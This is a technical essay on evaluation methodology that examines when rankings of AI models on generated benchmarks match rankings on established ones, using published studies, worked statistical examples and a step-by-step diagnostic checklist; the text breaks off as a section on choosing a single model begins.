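The exam results cover plenty of questions but fewer models. They are good evidence that generated exams can separate strong models from weak ones, such as the models in *YourBench*'s panel that averaged 80% and 50% on the original questions. The perfect rho doesn't show that generated questions can reliably order models a point or two apart, and the two near ties suggest that they can't.

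The remaining studies compare only four to six models, so they can support only rough conclusions. Maheshwari and colleagues' intent detection results are convincing evidence of general agreement. Van Elburg and colleagues' retrieval result is unlikely to be luck, because the same pattern appeared across several collections. Their low taus for language models are a reason for caution but don't prove that synthetic questions fail at this task.

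### What separates the high values from the low ones

Part of the difference comes from averaging. *YourBench*'s tau was 0.74 to 0.86 in the four subjects above and 1.00 after averaging over all seven. The average covers more questions, and a model's unusual strength in one generated subject can cancel a weakness in another. A builder who plans to use a suite for one subject should therefore look for results on single subjects.

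Agreement also depends on which model generates the questions, and how well a generator does depends on the format. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, different models wrote questions about the same passages. The table gives rho between the ranking on each model's questions and the ranking on the existing questions.

| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 |
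| gpt-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| gemma-3-4b | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Majurski and Matuszek conclude that the models that write good multiple-choice questions also write good open-ended ones. That holds for the best generators, but gemma-3-4b and gpt-4.1-mini did much better with open-ended questions, and phi-4 did much worse with them. Larger models also don't always write better suites, since gpt-4.1 was behind Llama 3.3 70B in both formats.

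Language can make a similar difference. When Claude judged the responses, Pombal and colleagues' Korean suite had a tau of 0.69 when Claude wrote the requests and 0.31 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. In English, the values were 0.71 and 0.51. These differences fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that agreement varies sharply between subjects and languages.

The instructions to the generator also affect agreement. When Yuan and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o mini for questions like those in MATH, the Pearson correlation with the real benchmark was 0.69. The table below shows how the correlation rose as they added steps to the procedure.

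| Procedure | Pearson correlation with MATH |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.69 |
| Varied attributes for each question | 0.76 |
| Choosing the most distinctive of several drafts | 0.78 |
| Checking each part of the question while writing it | 0.80 |
| Comparing conflicting solutions to find the right answer | 0.84 |
| Using difficult questions as models for harder ones | 0.88 |
| Adding strategies for making questions difficult | 0.94 |

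The simple prompt's low correlation wasn't due to unstable results. Rewording the description and generating another suite produced model scores that had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the first suite. Both suites gave nearly the same inaccurate scores, so more items from the same prompt would hardly help.

Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agreement improved a great deal over the first 100 requests, but increasing the number from 100 to 500 raised tau by only about 0.05. Varying other attributes of the requests as well as the topic could raise tau by more than 0.12.

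The scoring method can affect tau more than the choice of who writes the items. In Pombal and colleagues' English suite, the same requests and responses gave a tau of 0.71 when Claude judged the responses, 0.64 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.40 with Qwen2.5 7B. With Claude as the judge, tau was at least 0.51 whichever model wrote the requests, including one with 3 billion parameters. In Rahmani and colleagues' study, the same queries gave a tau of 0.16 or 0.86 depending on how the researchers decided which documents were relevant.

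The reference ranking also limits how high tau can go. The exam suites shared a subject and question format with their references, and both had answer keys. Pombal and colleagues compared one judge's scores with the votes of many people who had asked about other things. Even with real requests from Chatbot Arena, tau reached only 0.81 in English, so a synthetic suite with the same judge was unlikely to match the values in the exam studies.

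## Why can a ranking survive when the scores change?

*YourBench*'s generated social science questions were much harder than the originals, yet the models kept most of their order. This can happen if a single ability orders the models and a stronger model is more likely than a weaker one to solve any given item. A model's expected score on a suite is the average of its chances of solving each item. The stronger model has a higher chance on every item, so its expected score is higher whichever items the suite contains.

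A weaker model can outscore a stronger one on a short suite by luck. But as suites grow, actual scores approach expected scores, so two large suites rank the models in the same order even if one is much harder.

### A worked example with the Rasch model

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for school tests, places models and items on one scale. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty:

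chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

The table applies this to two models, one with ability 1 and one with ability 0.

| Item difficulty | Ability 1 | Ability 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1 point |
| −2 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 3 | 12% | 5% | 7 points |

The more able model leads in every row, but the gap shrinks from 23 points to 7 when the items become much easier or much harder. Chance is more likely to reverse a smaller gap. On 100 items of difficulty 0, the more able model scores higher more than 99.9% of the time. This falls to 97% at difficulty −2 and to about 76% at −4, counting a tie as half. A generated suite that is far too easy can therefore rank models in the wrong order even when the argument's assumptions hold.

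The argument also holds for curves other than the Rasch curve. Items can differ in how steeply success rises with ability, as long as it rises. A few bad items do little harm, because only the average over the suite has to rise. If the abler model leads by 7 points on 290 items and trails by 7 points on 10 items with wrong answer keys, it still leads by about 6.5 points overall.

### Checking the assumptions

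The assumption of a single ability is the most doubtful. Correlations between benchmarks are a first check on it. Epoch AI found them high enough to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is meant to capture a single capability factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) paired each of 132 benchmarks with the other benchmark that best predicted it, and the median correlation within these pairs was 0.97.

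That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it is the highest of many correlations and at least one of the fits used only five models. With five models and 130 unrelated candidates, at least one candidate would reach a correlation of 0.97 or stronger by chance slightly more than half the time. The paper also warns that a high correlation doesn't mean two benchmarks have similar content. The five models in that fit were all frontier models, and whichever was strongest overall tended to score highest on both benchmarks, as the single-ability argument predicts.

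A stricter check is whether one number per model and one per benchmark can reproduce the whole table of scores. A table is *rank one* if each score is the product of its model's number and its benchmark's number. If those numbers are all positive, every benchmark ranks the models identically. Zhang and colleagues report that their table became essentially rank one once every model had received the same training for each benchmark. Average tau after that training was still only 0.76, so benchmarks can order many pairs of models differently even when the table is close to rank one.

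Their result also shows that models have to be equally prepared for the task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the test. That family may lose its advantage on another format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked released models differently but agreed much better after each model had adapted to the task through reinforcement learning, which required no training set. A builder can run the same check on a synthetic suite and its reference. If agreement rises after adaptation, unequal preparation caused part of the disagreement.

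A builder can check that success rises with ability by computing each item's discrimination, which is its correlation with the rest of the suite. Ten models are too few to judge single items this way, so pooling items by topic, format or difficulty works better. A pool adds noise to the ranking if stronger models do no better on it, and may contain wrong answer keys if they do worse.

The last assumption is that the suites are long enough, which a split-half check can test.

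### What happened when researchers remade famous test sets

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. They collected photographs from the same website and period, had paid online workers check them, and kept 10,000. Nearly all of the 67 models they tested scored 10 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

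The order hardly changed. According to the published ranks, only 39 of the 2,211 pairs of models swapped places, which gives a tau of 0.96. The four best models changed order, and the fourth-place model moved to first, but the scores of those four were within 0.4 points of one another on the old images and 0.1 on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues found that a one-point lead on the old test images became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new ones, so better models lost slightly less. If scores had dropped because years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the most recent models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

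They also changed the difficulty by building two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, using images that a larger share of the workers had matched to the label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. For all three sets, old and new scores lay close to a straight line.

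To explain the line, Recht and colleagues propose a close relative of the Rasch model. Model j has a skill s, an image has a difficulty t, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − t). If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy on the whole test set is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy puts it on the *probit* scale. On this scale, accuracy is a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one test set is also a linear function of accuracy on another. Because the slope is positive, only chance can change the order of the models. If the test sets differ only in average difficulty, every model's accuracy shifts by the same amount on this scale.

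A shift of 0.32 fits several of the real scores quite well.

| Model | Old accuracy | Predicted after the shift | Actual new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.8% | 67.0% |

Recht and colleagues offer this as a plausible illustration rather than the true explanation.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how general the pattern was, using more than 3,000 trained models. The paper measured the fit of each line by R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for. The last column below converts R² to an approximate tau with the arcsine formula for normally distributed scores.

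| Change of test set | Models | R² | Approximate tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to the remade ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 | 0.92 |
| Rendered objects with new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 | 0.78 |
| The same cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 | 0.52 |

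The third row is the closest to a synthetic benchmark, because a computer rendered all the images. In the wildlife results, however, the pretrained models followed a different line from the others, and two models on different lines can change order even when each line fits well.

Miller and colleagues also found cases where scores on the old data didn't reliably predict scores on new data. When detecting tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Adding random noise to ordinary photographs also weakened the relationship between old and new scores. New data can therefore look like the old even though accuracy on it depends on something the old scores didn't measure.

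Most of these comparisons kept the categories or the source of the images the same. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed nearly everything except the dataset's size. They chose 1,000 categories that do not appear in ImageNet and selected images from the web by their captions, with no human labelling. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on this dataset. The best design reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's improvement over AlexNet was also about the same on both datasets.

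Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the tuning budget for every design in advance, so it would have been hard to produce this result by adjusting the training until the expected order appeared. A random order of the nine designs would match with a probability of 1 in 362,880. However, the designs span many years of progress and a range of 28 points on ImageNet, so most pairs were easy to order. Salaudeen and Hardt also acknowledge that designs of similar ability are hard to order reliably, and they cite earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to smaller, older image collections.

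The retraining is a more serious limit for synthetic benchmarks. ImageNot shows that the same model designs perform best when researchers train them on new data. A synthetic benchmark usually tests released models without retraining them, and their developers trained them on different data. The image results are therefore closer to Zhang and colleagues' comparisons after equal training than to an ordinary language model leaderboard.

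In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet from web images selected by caption. Models trained on the original did much worse on the new version, but according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, their rankings stayed stable. These models had all trained on ImageNet, though, so none had an unusual advantage from its training.

### Which revisions changed the order in Physics-IQ?

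Scores can also move because someone revises the benchmark. Physics-IQ tests video generators on real films of physical experiments, such as a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck. A generator receives the start of the scene and a text description, and the score measures how closely its continuation matches the real film. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, made three revisions:

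- They calculated a score for each video before averaging, instead of combining totals for the whole dataset.
- They removed movement unrelated to the experiment from the reference recordings.
- They corrected unclear descriptions and rewrote all of them in the style each generator's developer recommends.

They tested every combination on six generators. The table shows the effect of each revision alone and of all three together.

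| Generator | Original | New formula | Cleaned recordings | New descriptions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 39.4 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.3 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 26.4 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 12.4 | 25.3 | 26.5 |
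| Tau with the original order | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Two models keep their order as long as the difference between their score changes is smaller than the original gap between them. The new formula raised every score by 2 to 4 points and did not change the order. Cleaning the recordings also kept the order, but it cut Wan's lead over Grok from 2.5 points to 0.5, because Wan lost 4.3 points and Grok lost 2.3.

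The new descriptions affected the generators much more unevenly. Sora gained 12.6 points, largely because it stopped adding unwanted camera movement, while Wan lost 1.9. Three of the 15 pairs changed order. Scores under the old descriptions had depended on both physical understanding and how a generator handled a vague request, so no single ability determined the ranking. A fourth pair, Wan and HunyuanVideo, changed order only when the researchers combined the new descriptions with the cleaned recordings.

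Some of the reversals are between models that nearly tied. P-Video and Cosmos were originally 0.8 points apart, and each model's score varied by about 2 points between runs. Rädsch and colleagues resampled the generated videos and found an average tau of 0.51 between the original and fully revised rankings. Their intervals show that random variation in the generated videos doesn't explain the disagreement. However, they drew from four runs of the same 198 test videos, so the intervals don't measure how much tau would vary with a different choice of experiments.

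The largest change came from the Sora 2 service rather than the benchmark. In a single run from October 2025, Sora 2 scored 42.8 with the original descriptions and scoring, which would have put it first. The score of 12.7 in the table is from April 2026 and puts it last. Comparing old leaderboard scores with scores from a new run can therefore fail to preserve a ranking because a service has changed while keeping its name.

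### Does the order survive only because the panels are wide?

Tau rises when a panel includes models that are far apart in strength, so these rankings may have survived because AlexNet is much worse than its successors, which any reasonable test would show. The fair test is to compare models of similar strength, and Recht and colleagues' published scores make this possible.

| Models compared | Range of original scores | Tau |
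|---|---|---|
| All 67 | 62 points | 0.96 |
| The 30 models from 12th to 41st place | 4.5 points | 0.92 |
| Five neighbours, averaged over all such groups | 0.8 points (median) | 0.64 |

Agreement falls as the models' scores get closer, but a few very weak models can't explain a tau of 0.92 among 30 models that are all within 4.5 points of one another. The remaining disagreement is also about what chance would produce. If these 30 models were evenly spaced and any two had different outcomes on 10 to 15% of the images, sampling alone would reverse roughly 20 of their 435 pairs, and 17 were actually reversed.

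Here, the order of similar models survived about as well as it could with that many images. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the models were trained on the same images and many were variants of the same few designs. The test sets were also large, with 50,000 old images and 10,000 new ones. With a perfect replica of only 300 items, the expected tau for the same 30 models would be about 0.48.

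The evidence for language models is weaker. Agreement was also lower among similar models in data from Perlitz and colleagues and from Pombal and colleagues, but without a chance ceiling for the same models, we can't tell whether near ties or real differences between the suites lowered it.

A wide panel doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranked 29 models on two suites written in Swedish and compared each ranking with one from a matching set of MMLU questions. Tau-b was 0.89 for Skolprov, which is mainly science and medical questions, but 0.51 for SwedishFacts, which is mostly cultural trivia. SwedishFacts has more than twice as many items, so a shortage of questions probably doesn't explain its lower tau-b. Knowledge of Sweden is probably partly separate from a model's general ability.

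## Why can a ranking change when the new items look sound?

Reading a generated item can show whether the question is clear and the answer right, but not whether the suite as a whole favours some models over others. It may do so because of what it covers, how easy it is, errors in its answer key that some models share, or which model wrote it. The ranking may also change because the reference benchmark is flawed.

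### A different mix of content

Suppose model A scores 80% on recall questions and 60% on reasoning questions, while model B scores 70% and 75%. The table gives their overall scores on two suites with different proportions of recall and reasoning questions.

| Suite | Recall items | Reasoning items | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 30% | 74 | 71.5 |
| Synthetic | 40% | 60% | 68 | 73 |

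A ranking can change even when every new item is sound, because the new suite may mix item types in different proportions. If model A leads model B by 10 points on recall and trails by 15 on reasoning, A scores higher overall only when recall makes up more than 60% of the suite. If the new suite reverses their order because recall's share is below 60%, writing more items in the same proportions would make the reversal more certain.

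Models with uneven abilities are the most likely to change rank this way. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers under different tests and scoring methods. The three models whose ranks varied most had all received extra training for finance or medicine, and one of them moved across nine places. The scoring methods varied too, so the content of the tests doesn't explain all of this movement.

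A builder can also change the mix of items by accident when filtering. In *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each item is a pair of conversations with an AI assistant, one of which contains a planted flaw. The model under test has to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 pairs, including 171 with a needless refusal and 174 with a disorganized answer. After filtering, 140 of the refusals remained but only 30 of the disorganized answers. The disorganized answers had the right facts in a muddled order, and the checking model often rejected them as too clear to count as flawed.

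To test for a change of mix, the builder labels the items in both suites with the same categories and compares the models within each one. If the mix explains the change in ranking, weighting the synthetic categories by their proportions in the reference suite should restore the order. In the example, A returns to 74 and B to 71.5. If the models change places within a category, the proportions can't be the whole explanation.

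Reweighting makes scores noisier because some items count more than others. If the synthetic suite has 120 recall and 180 reasoning items, giving recall 70% of the weight makes the 300 items about as precise as 218 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also doesn't settle which mix is better, because that depends on the use. A buyer whose work is mostly reasoning should prefer the original synthetic ranking.

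### Items that are too easy

When items are very easy, models' scores bunch near the top, as in the Rasch example, and chance can reverse their order. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found that generated questions can be easier than human ones even when reviewers judge them valid at least as often. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions for two reading tests, CondaQA (negation) and DROP (quantities). Language researchers judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the originals. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%.

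The researchers then kept a question only if one of them judged it valid and at least two of three people agreed on its answer. The table shows how five models scored. CondaQA scores are percentages of right answers, and DROP scores measure word overlap with the right answer.

| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
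| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| Best minus worst | 11.2 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 16.3 |

Scores on DROP rose by 17 to 24 points, but the order of the models stayed the same. On CondaQA most scores rose less, yet six of the ten pairs changed order, giving a tau of −0.20. The models' scores were much closer together on the original CondaQA questions, so the gaps between them could shrink less before the order became unstable.

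Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models. The CondaQA result is weak support for that because it had only 59 generated questions. Each question is worth 1.7 points, and the standard error of a score is about 5 points. GPT-4o gained 14 points on Llama, about twice the standard error of that change, but this was the largest of ten such changes, so much of the reordering could be chance. The evidence that the new questions were easier is stronger, since every score rose on both tests.

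The generated CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words against 27. Gill and colleagues suggest that their step-by-step prompts and filters may have made the questions more valid but easier. A question that passes several clarity checks may leave little to work out.

A simple way to detect this problem is to count the items that every model gets right. These items add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect the order. Tang and colleagues dropped 118 of their 821 remaining pairs because all 21 models gave equally correct or equally incorrect answers. If all models do equally well on 180 of a suite's 300 items, only the other 120 affect the ranking.

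The builder can then write harder items on the same topics and see whether the ranking moves back towards the reference. If it does, the ranking probably changed because the earlier items were too easy. If the gaps between models' scores widen but the ranking still differs from the reference, the new suite may be measuring a different ability.

### Errors in the answer key

Wrong keys do little harm when they have nothing to do with which models are being compared. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key. If no model happens to give the wrongly keyed answers, each model loses a share e of its points, and

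observed gap = true gap × (1 − e).

With 5% of answer keys wrong, a two-point lead shrinks to 1.9 points. The effect is twice as large on yes-or-no questions, because a wrong key gives the point to a model that answers wrongly. If a fraction e of these keys is wrong, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so even with 10% wrong, a two-point lead is still 1.6 points. Random errors therefore act much like a shortage of items, making near ties less reliable but rarely reversing a clear lead.

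A ranking can reverse when some models share the generator's errors. Suppose a suite has 285 sound items and 15 with wrong answer keys. Model A solves 240 of the sound items and model B solves 234. B shares many of the generator's errors and gives the keyed answer on 10 of the 15 bad items, while A does so on only 2. B then scores 244 and A scores 242. Ambiguous questions can have the same effect if B's interpretation tends to match the generator's.

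Human review doesn't reliably catch such errors. In the audit by Zheng and colleagues, two raters scored whether each answer key was correct. Their agreement was 0.02, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. The researchers attribute this partly to raters using the scale differently and to most items receiving high marks. The raters agreed much more often about whether an item had a fatal flaw, but mainly because they flagged few items.

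Items with bad labels also tend to end up among the hardest, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Tang and colleagues checked 120 of their conversation pairs and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the pairs that the fewest models solved. They therefore dropped the hardest 5% of pairs from the final suite. Putting those pairs back hardly changed the ranking (rho of at least 0.997). This suggests that a few bad labels have little effect on a ranking, although the 21 models varied so widely in ability that their order would have been hard to change.

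Zheng and colleagues report that, across six generators, those with more discarded items also wrote items with lower discrimination, with a correlation of −0.62. The correlation falls to about −0.15 without gpt-5-mini, which had the fewest discarded items and the highest discrimination, so it is limited evidence that faulty items weaken a ranking.

Checking a whole answer key is expensive. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers. But to investigate one reversal, a builder needs to check only the items on which the two models had different results, which might be 45 out of 300. Experts should answer these items without seeing the key or knowing which model solved them. They should check both the items only A solved and those only B solved, because checking only one group would bias the comparison. If B's lead disappears once the builder corrects the key, shared errors were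 the cause.

### Generators that favour themselves

A model may do better on text that resembles its own and may give higher marks to answers in its own style. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured these two effects separately for translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated the texts into English.

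For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations from 1 to 3. Their measure of self-preference is

a model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks.

A negative value means that a model ranks itself better than the others rank it. The table gives the averages over the four languages.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
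| Wrote the texts, with an independent program scoring the translations | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged translations of texts written by people | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models did both jobs, each came first on its own benchmark. GPT's benchmark ranked GPT first, Gemini second and Claude third, while Claude's benchmark reversed that order, giving a tau of −1 between the two rankings.

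Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases add up. All three models did favour themselves more when they both wrote and judged than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT favoured themselves at least as much when they only judged. The judging test used different texts, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that replacing the judge would remove more bias than replacing the writer.

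The writing effect seems to come from repetitive text. In Bemba and Aymara, where the models are weaker, each model relied on its own stock phrases, and 22% of Gemini's texts repeated a phrase over and over. Gemini was slightly better than the other two at turning its own broken texts into normal English. When Xu and colleagues kept only the 50 most varied texts from each set of 200, self-preference from writing was clearly smaller than with the 50 most repetitive. When the model also acted as judge, choosing varied texts made almost no difference for GPT.

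Self-preference was weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into the other languages. For chatbot requests in English and Korean, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but about −0.2 for GPT in both languages, much the same as GPT's result in Bemba. Using a well-known language is therefore only a partial safeguard. The measure also treats the other two models' rankings as the truth, and those models may be biased too.

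Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test on a larger panel by replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer and keeping the rest of their procedure the same. GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, and Opus rose from eleventh to third. Tau between the two rankings was 0.81 with all 21 models and 0.91 without the two writers.

The two suites ordered 20 of 210 model pairs differently, and 12 of those 20 pairs included GPT-5.5 or Opus. About 31% of the pairs that included at least one of these two writers changed order, compared with 5% of the rest. The second suite had only 107 usable items, so chance may explain much of the remaining disagreement. The tau of 0.81 doesn't show that most of the disagreement came from two models, so a reader who saw only that figure might think the whole ranking was somewhat unstable.

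The design of *RankJudge* probably makes this worse. The right answer is the flaw the writer meant to plant, so a model whose standard for "evasive" or "disorganized" matches the writer's has an advantage.

Zheng and colleagues found much smaller effects. On English computer science questions, they compared each model family's accuracy on items it wrote with its accuracy on the other items. Most gaps were between 0 and 3 percentage points, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own items. They warn that a negative gap can arise because a family writes harder questions.

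Their published accuracies allow a rough correction. The third column below shows how much easier each family's suite was than the others for the whole panel. The last column is the own-family gap minus that difference, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Family | Own-family gap | How much easier its suite was | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
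| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Correcting for difficulty removes Qwen's negative gap, because its questions were hard for every model, but explains only about a third of Claude's gap. The other corrected gaps are within about a point of zero, which is less than the noise from about 250 items per suite. These results show no sign of self-preference, though an effect of a point or two could go undetected.

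These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. Most of Zheng and colleagues' questions had a fixed answer key, so no model judged those answers, and the generators wrote in English. Self-preference is a greater concern for a benchmark builder when a model judges free-form answers, or when the generator writes in a language it handles poorly.

Self-preference can also be hard to see in tau, because it affects only the pairs that include the favoured model. In a panel of ten models spaced one point apart, an unearned gain of 2.6 points lifts a model past two rivals and lowers tau by only 0.09. The builder should recompute tau without the generator's family, then have a model from another family write a second suite. If the generator ranks lower on the second suite and the other models keep their order, self-preference is the likely cause. To check whether the bias comes from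 writing the items or judging the answers, the builder can have a different judge score the original answers.

### Faults in the reference

These explanations all assume that the reference ranking is right. But some models may have ranked higher in it because they had already seen the questions or trained on similar ones.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K. The two sets were very similar. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they identified the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 from GSM1k.

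Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Uneven drops can change a ranking. For example, a model that leads another by 2 points on GSM8K would fall behind if it lost 8 points on the new problems and the other lost 5. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, so the drops weren't just noise in single scores.

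Leaked questions explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned the GSM8K text a higher probability, a possible sign that they had seen it in training, tended to drop more, but the relationship was weak (tau of 0.29). One model with a large drop showed little sign of having memorized the text. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark.

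Outsiders can rarely check for leaks directly. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with test data.

Training on problems similar to a test's is different from training on the test itself. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) don't regard the former as cheating, though it can distort comparisons between models. As described earlier, established benchmarks agree better when every model is first given the same training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found near-perfect agreement after such training even within a single model family, where rankings had sometimes disagreed strongly.

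The result depends on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, one small model's MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on which set of 1,000 examples it trained on. In the paper's alternative, each model trains first on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever it gives its most frequent answer to a question. Changing the initial question moved the MATH500 score by less than 1 point.

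In the same paper, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training had reported scores averaging 27 points above the original model's, but the gap almost vanished after all the models had gone through the two steps. A ranking that mixes such versions with their originals may therefore largely reflect which models had been prepared for the test.

To check for leaks, the builder can have people write new questions that closely match the reference benchmark, as in GSM1k. If the ranking on those questions is closer to the synthetic ranking than to the reference ranking, the low tau is evidence against the reference benchmark. To check for uneven preparation, it is better to give all the models the same training before both tests, though this wouldn't necessarily remove an advantage from memorized questions.

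### Telling the causes apart

The cheapest checks use answers the builder already has, so they should come first.

1. **Score both suites the same way.** Use the same prompts and the same rules for extracting and marking answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, two tests of the same cybersecurity skill moved some models by up to five places, and they differed in these rules.
2. **Rule out chance.** Compare tau with the value for two equally small samples of the reference, as Diddee and colleagues do. Then set aside reversals between models that are too close to separate. Yauney and colleagues call the smallest gap that a suite can reliably order its *minimum detectable ability difference*. If no larger gaps have reversed, the suite needs more items.
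3. **Count the unanimous items.** If most items are right for every model, add harder ones before looking for subtler causes.
4. **Reweight the categories.** If the reference's proportions restore the order, the mix of content was responsible.
5. **Leave out the generator's family.** If the remaining models agree much better, try another writer and another judge.
6. **Check the key where the reversed models differ.** If corrections restore the order, some models shared the generator's errors.
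7. **Test the reference.** Write matched new questions, or train every model equally, and see which ranking moves.

In the six-model example, D led E by 8 points on the reference but trailed by 1 point on the 300-item synthetic suite. This 9-point shift is too large to attribute to chance. The two models' results differed on 45 synthetic items, with D alone solving 21 and E alone solving 24.

Suppose the reference is 70% recall and the synthetic suite is 40%. The mix would explain the whole reversal only if D led by 17 points on recall and trailed by 13 on reasoning. Nearly all of D's 21 items would then have to be recall and nearly all of E's 24 reasoning. If the builder finds that 12 of D's items and 8 of E's are recall, reweighting to the reference mix puts D ahead by only about 1 point, so the mix accounts for about 2 of the 9 points that D lost.

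Next the builder has experts answer the 45 questions. Suppose they find that six of the items credited only to E have wrong answer keys, and that D answered all six correctly. With the keys corrected, D gets 27 of the 45 items and E gets 18, so D leads by 3 points even before reweighting. If E comes from the generator's family, it likely matched the wrong keys because the two models share errors.

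That still leaves D's lead several points smaller than it was on the reference. The builder could have people write new questions to match the reference. If D's lead on those is also only 3 or 4 points, its lead on the reference was probably too large.

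## What should be reported besides tau?

Tau gives every pair of models the same weight, but someone choosing a model cares mostly about the top of the ranking, and a developer comparing two versions of one model cares about a single pair. The table below lists suitable measures for three common uses of a ranking.

| Use | What can go wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one model | The synthetic suite's winner is much worse than the best model | Score lost by picking the winner |
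| Drawing up a shortlist | The shortlist omits a strong model | Changes in the top places |
| Tracking progress | The suite misses or distorts an improvement | Pairs the suite can separate, and errors in the gains |

### Picking one model

The *loss at the top* is

highest reference score − reference score of the synthetic suite's winner.

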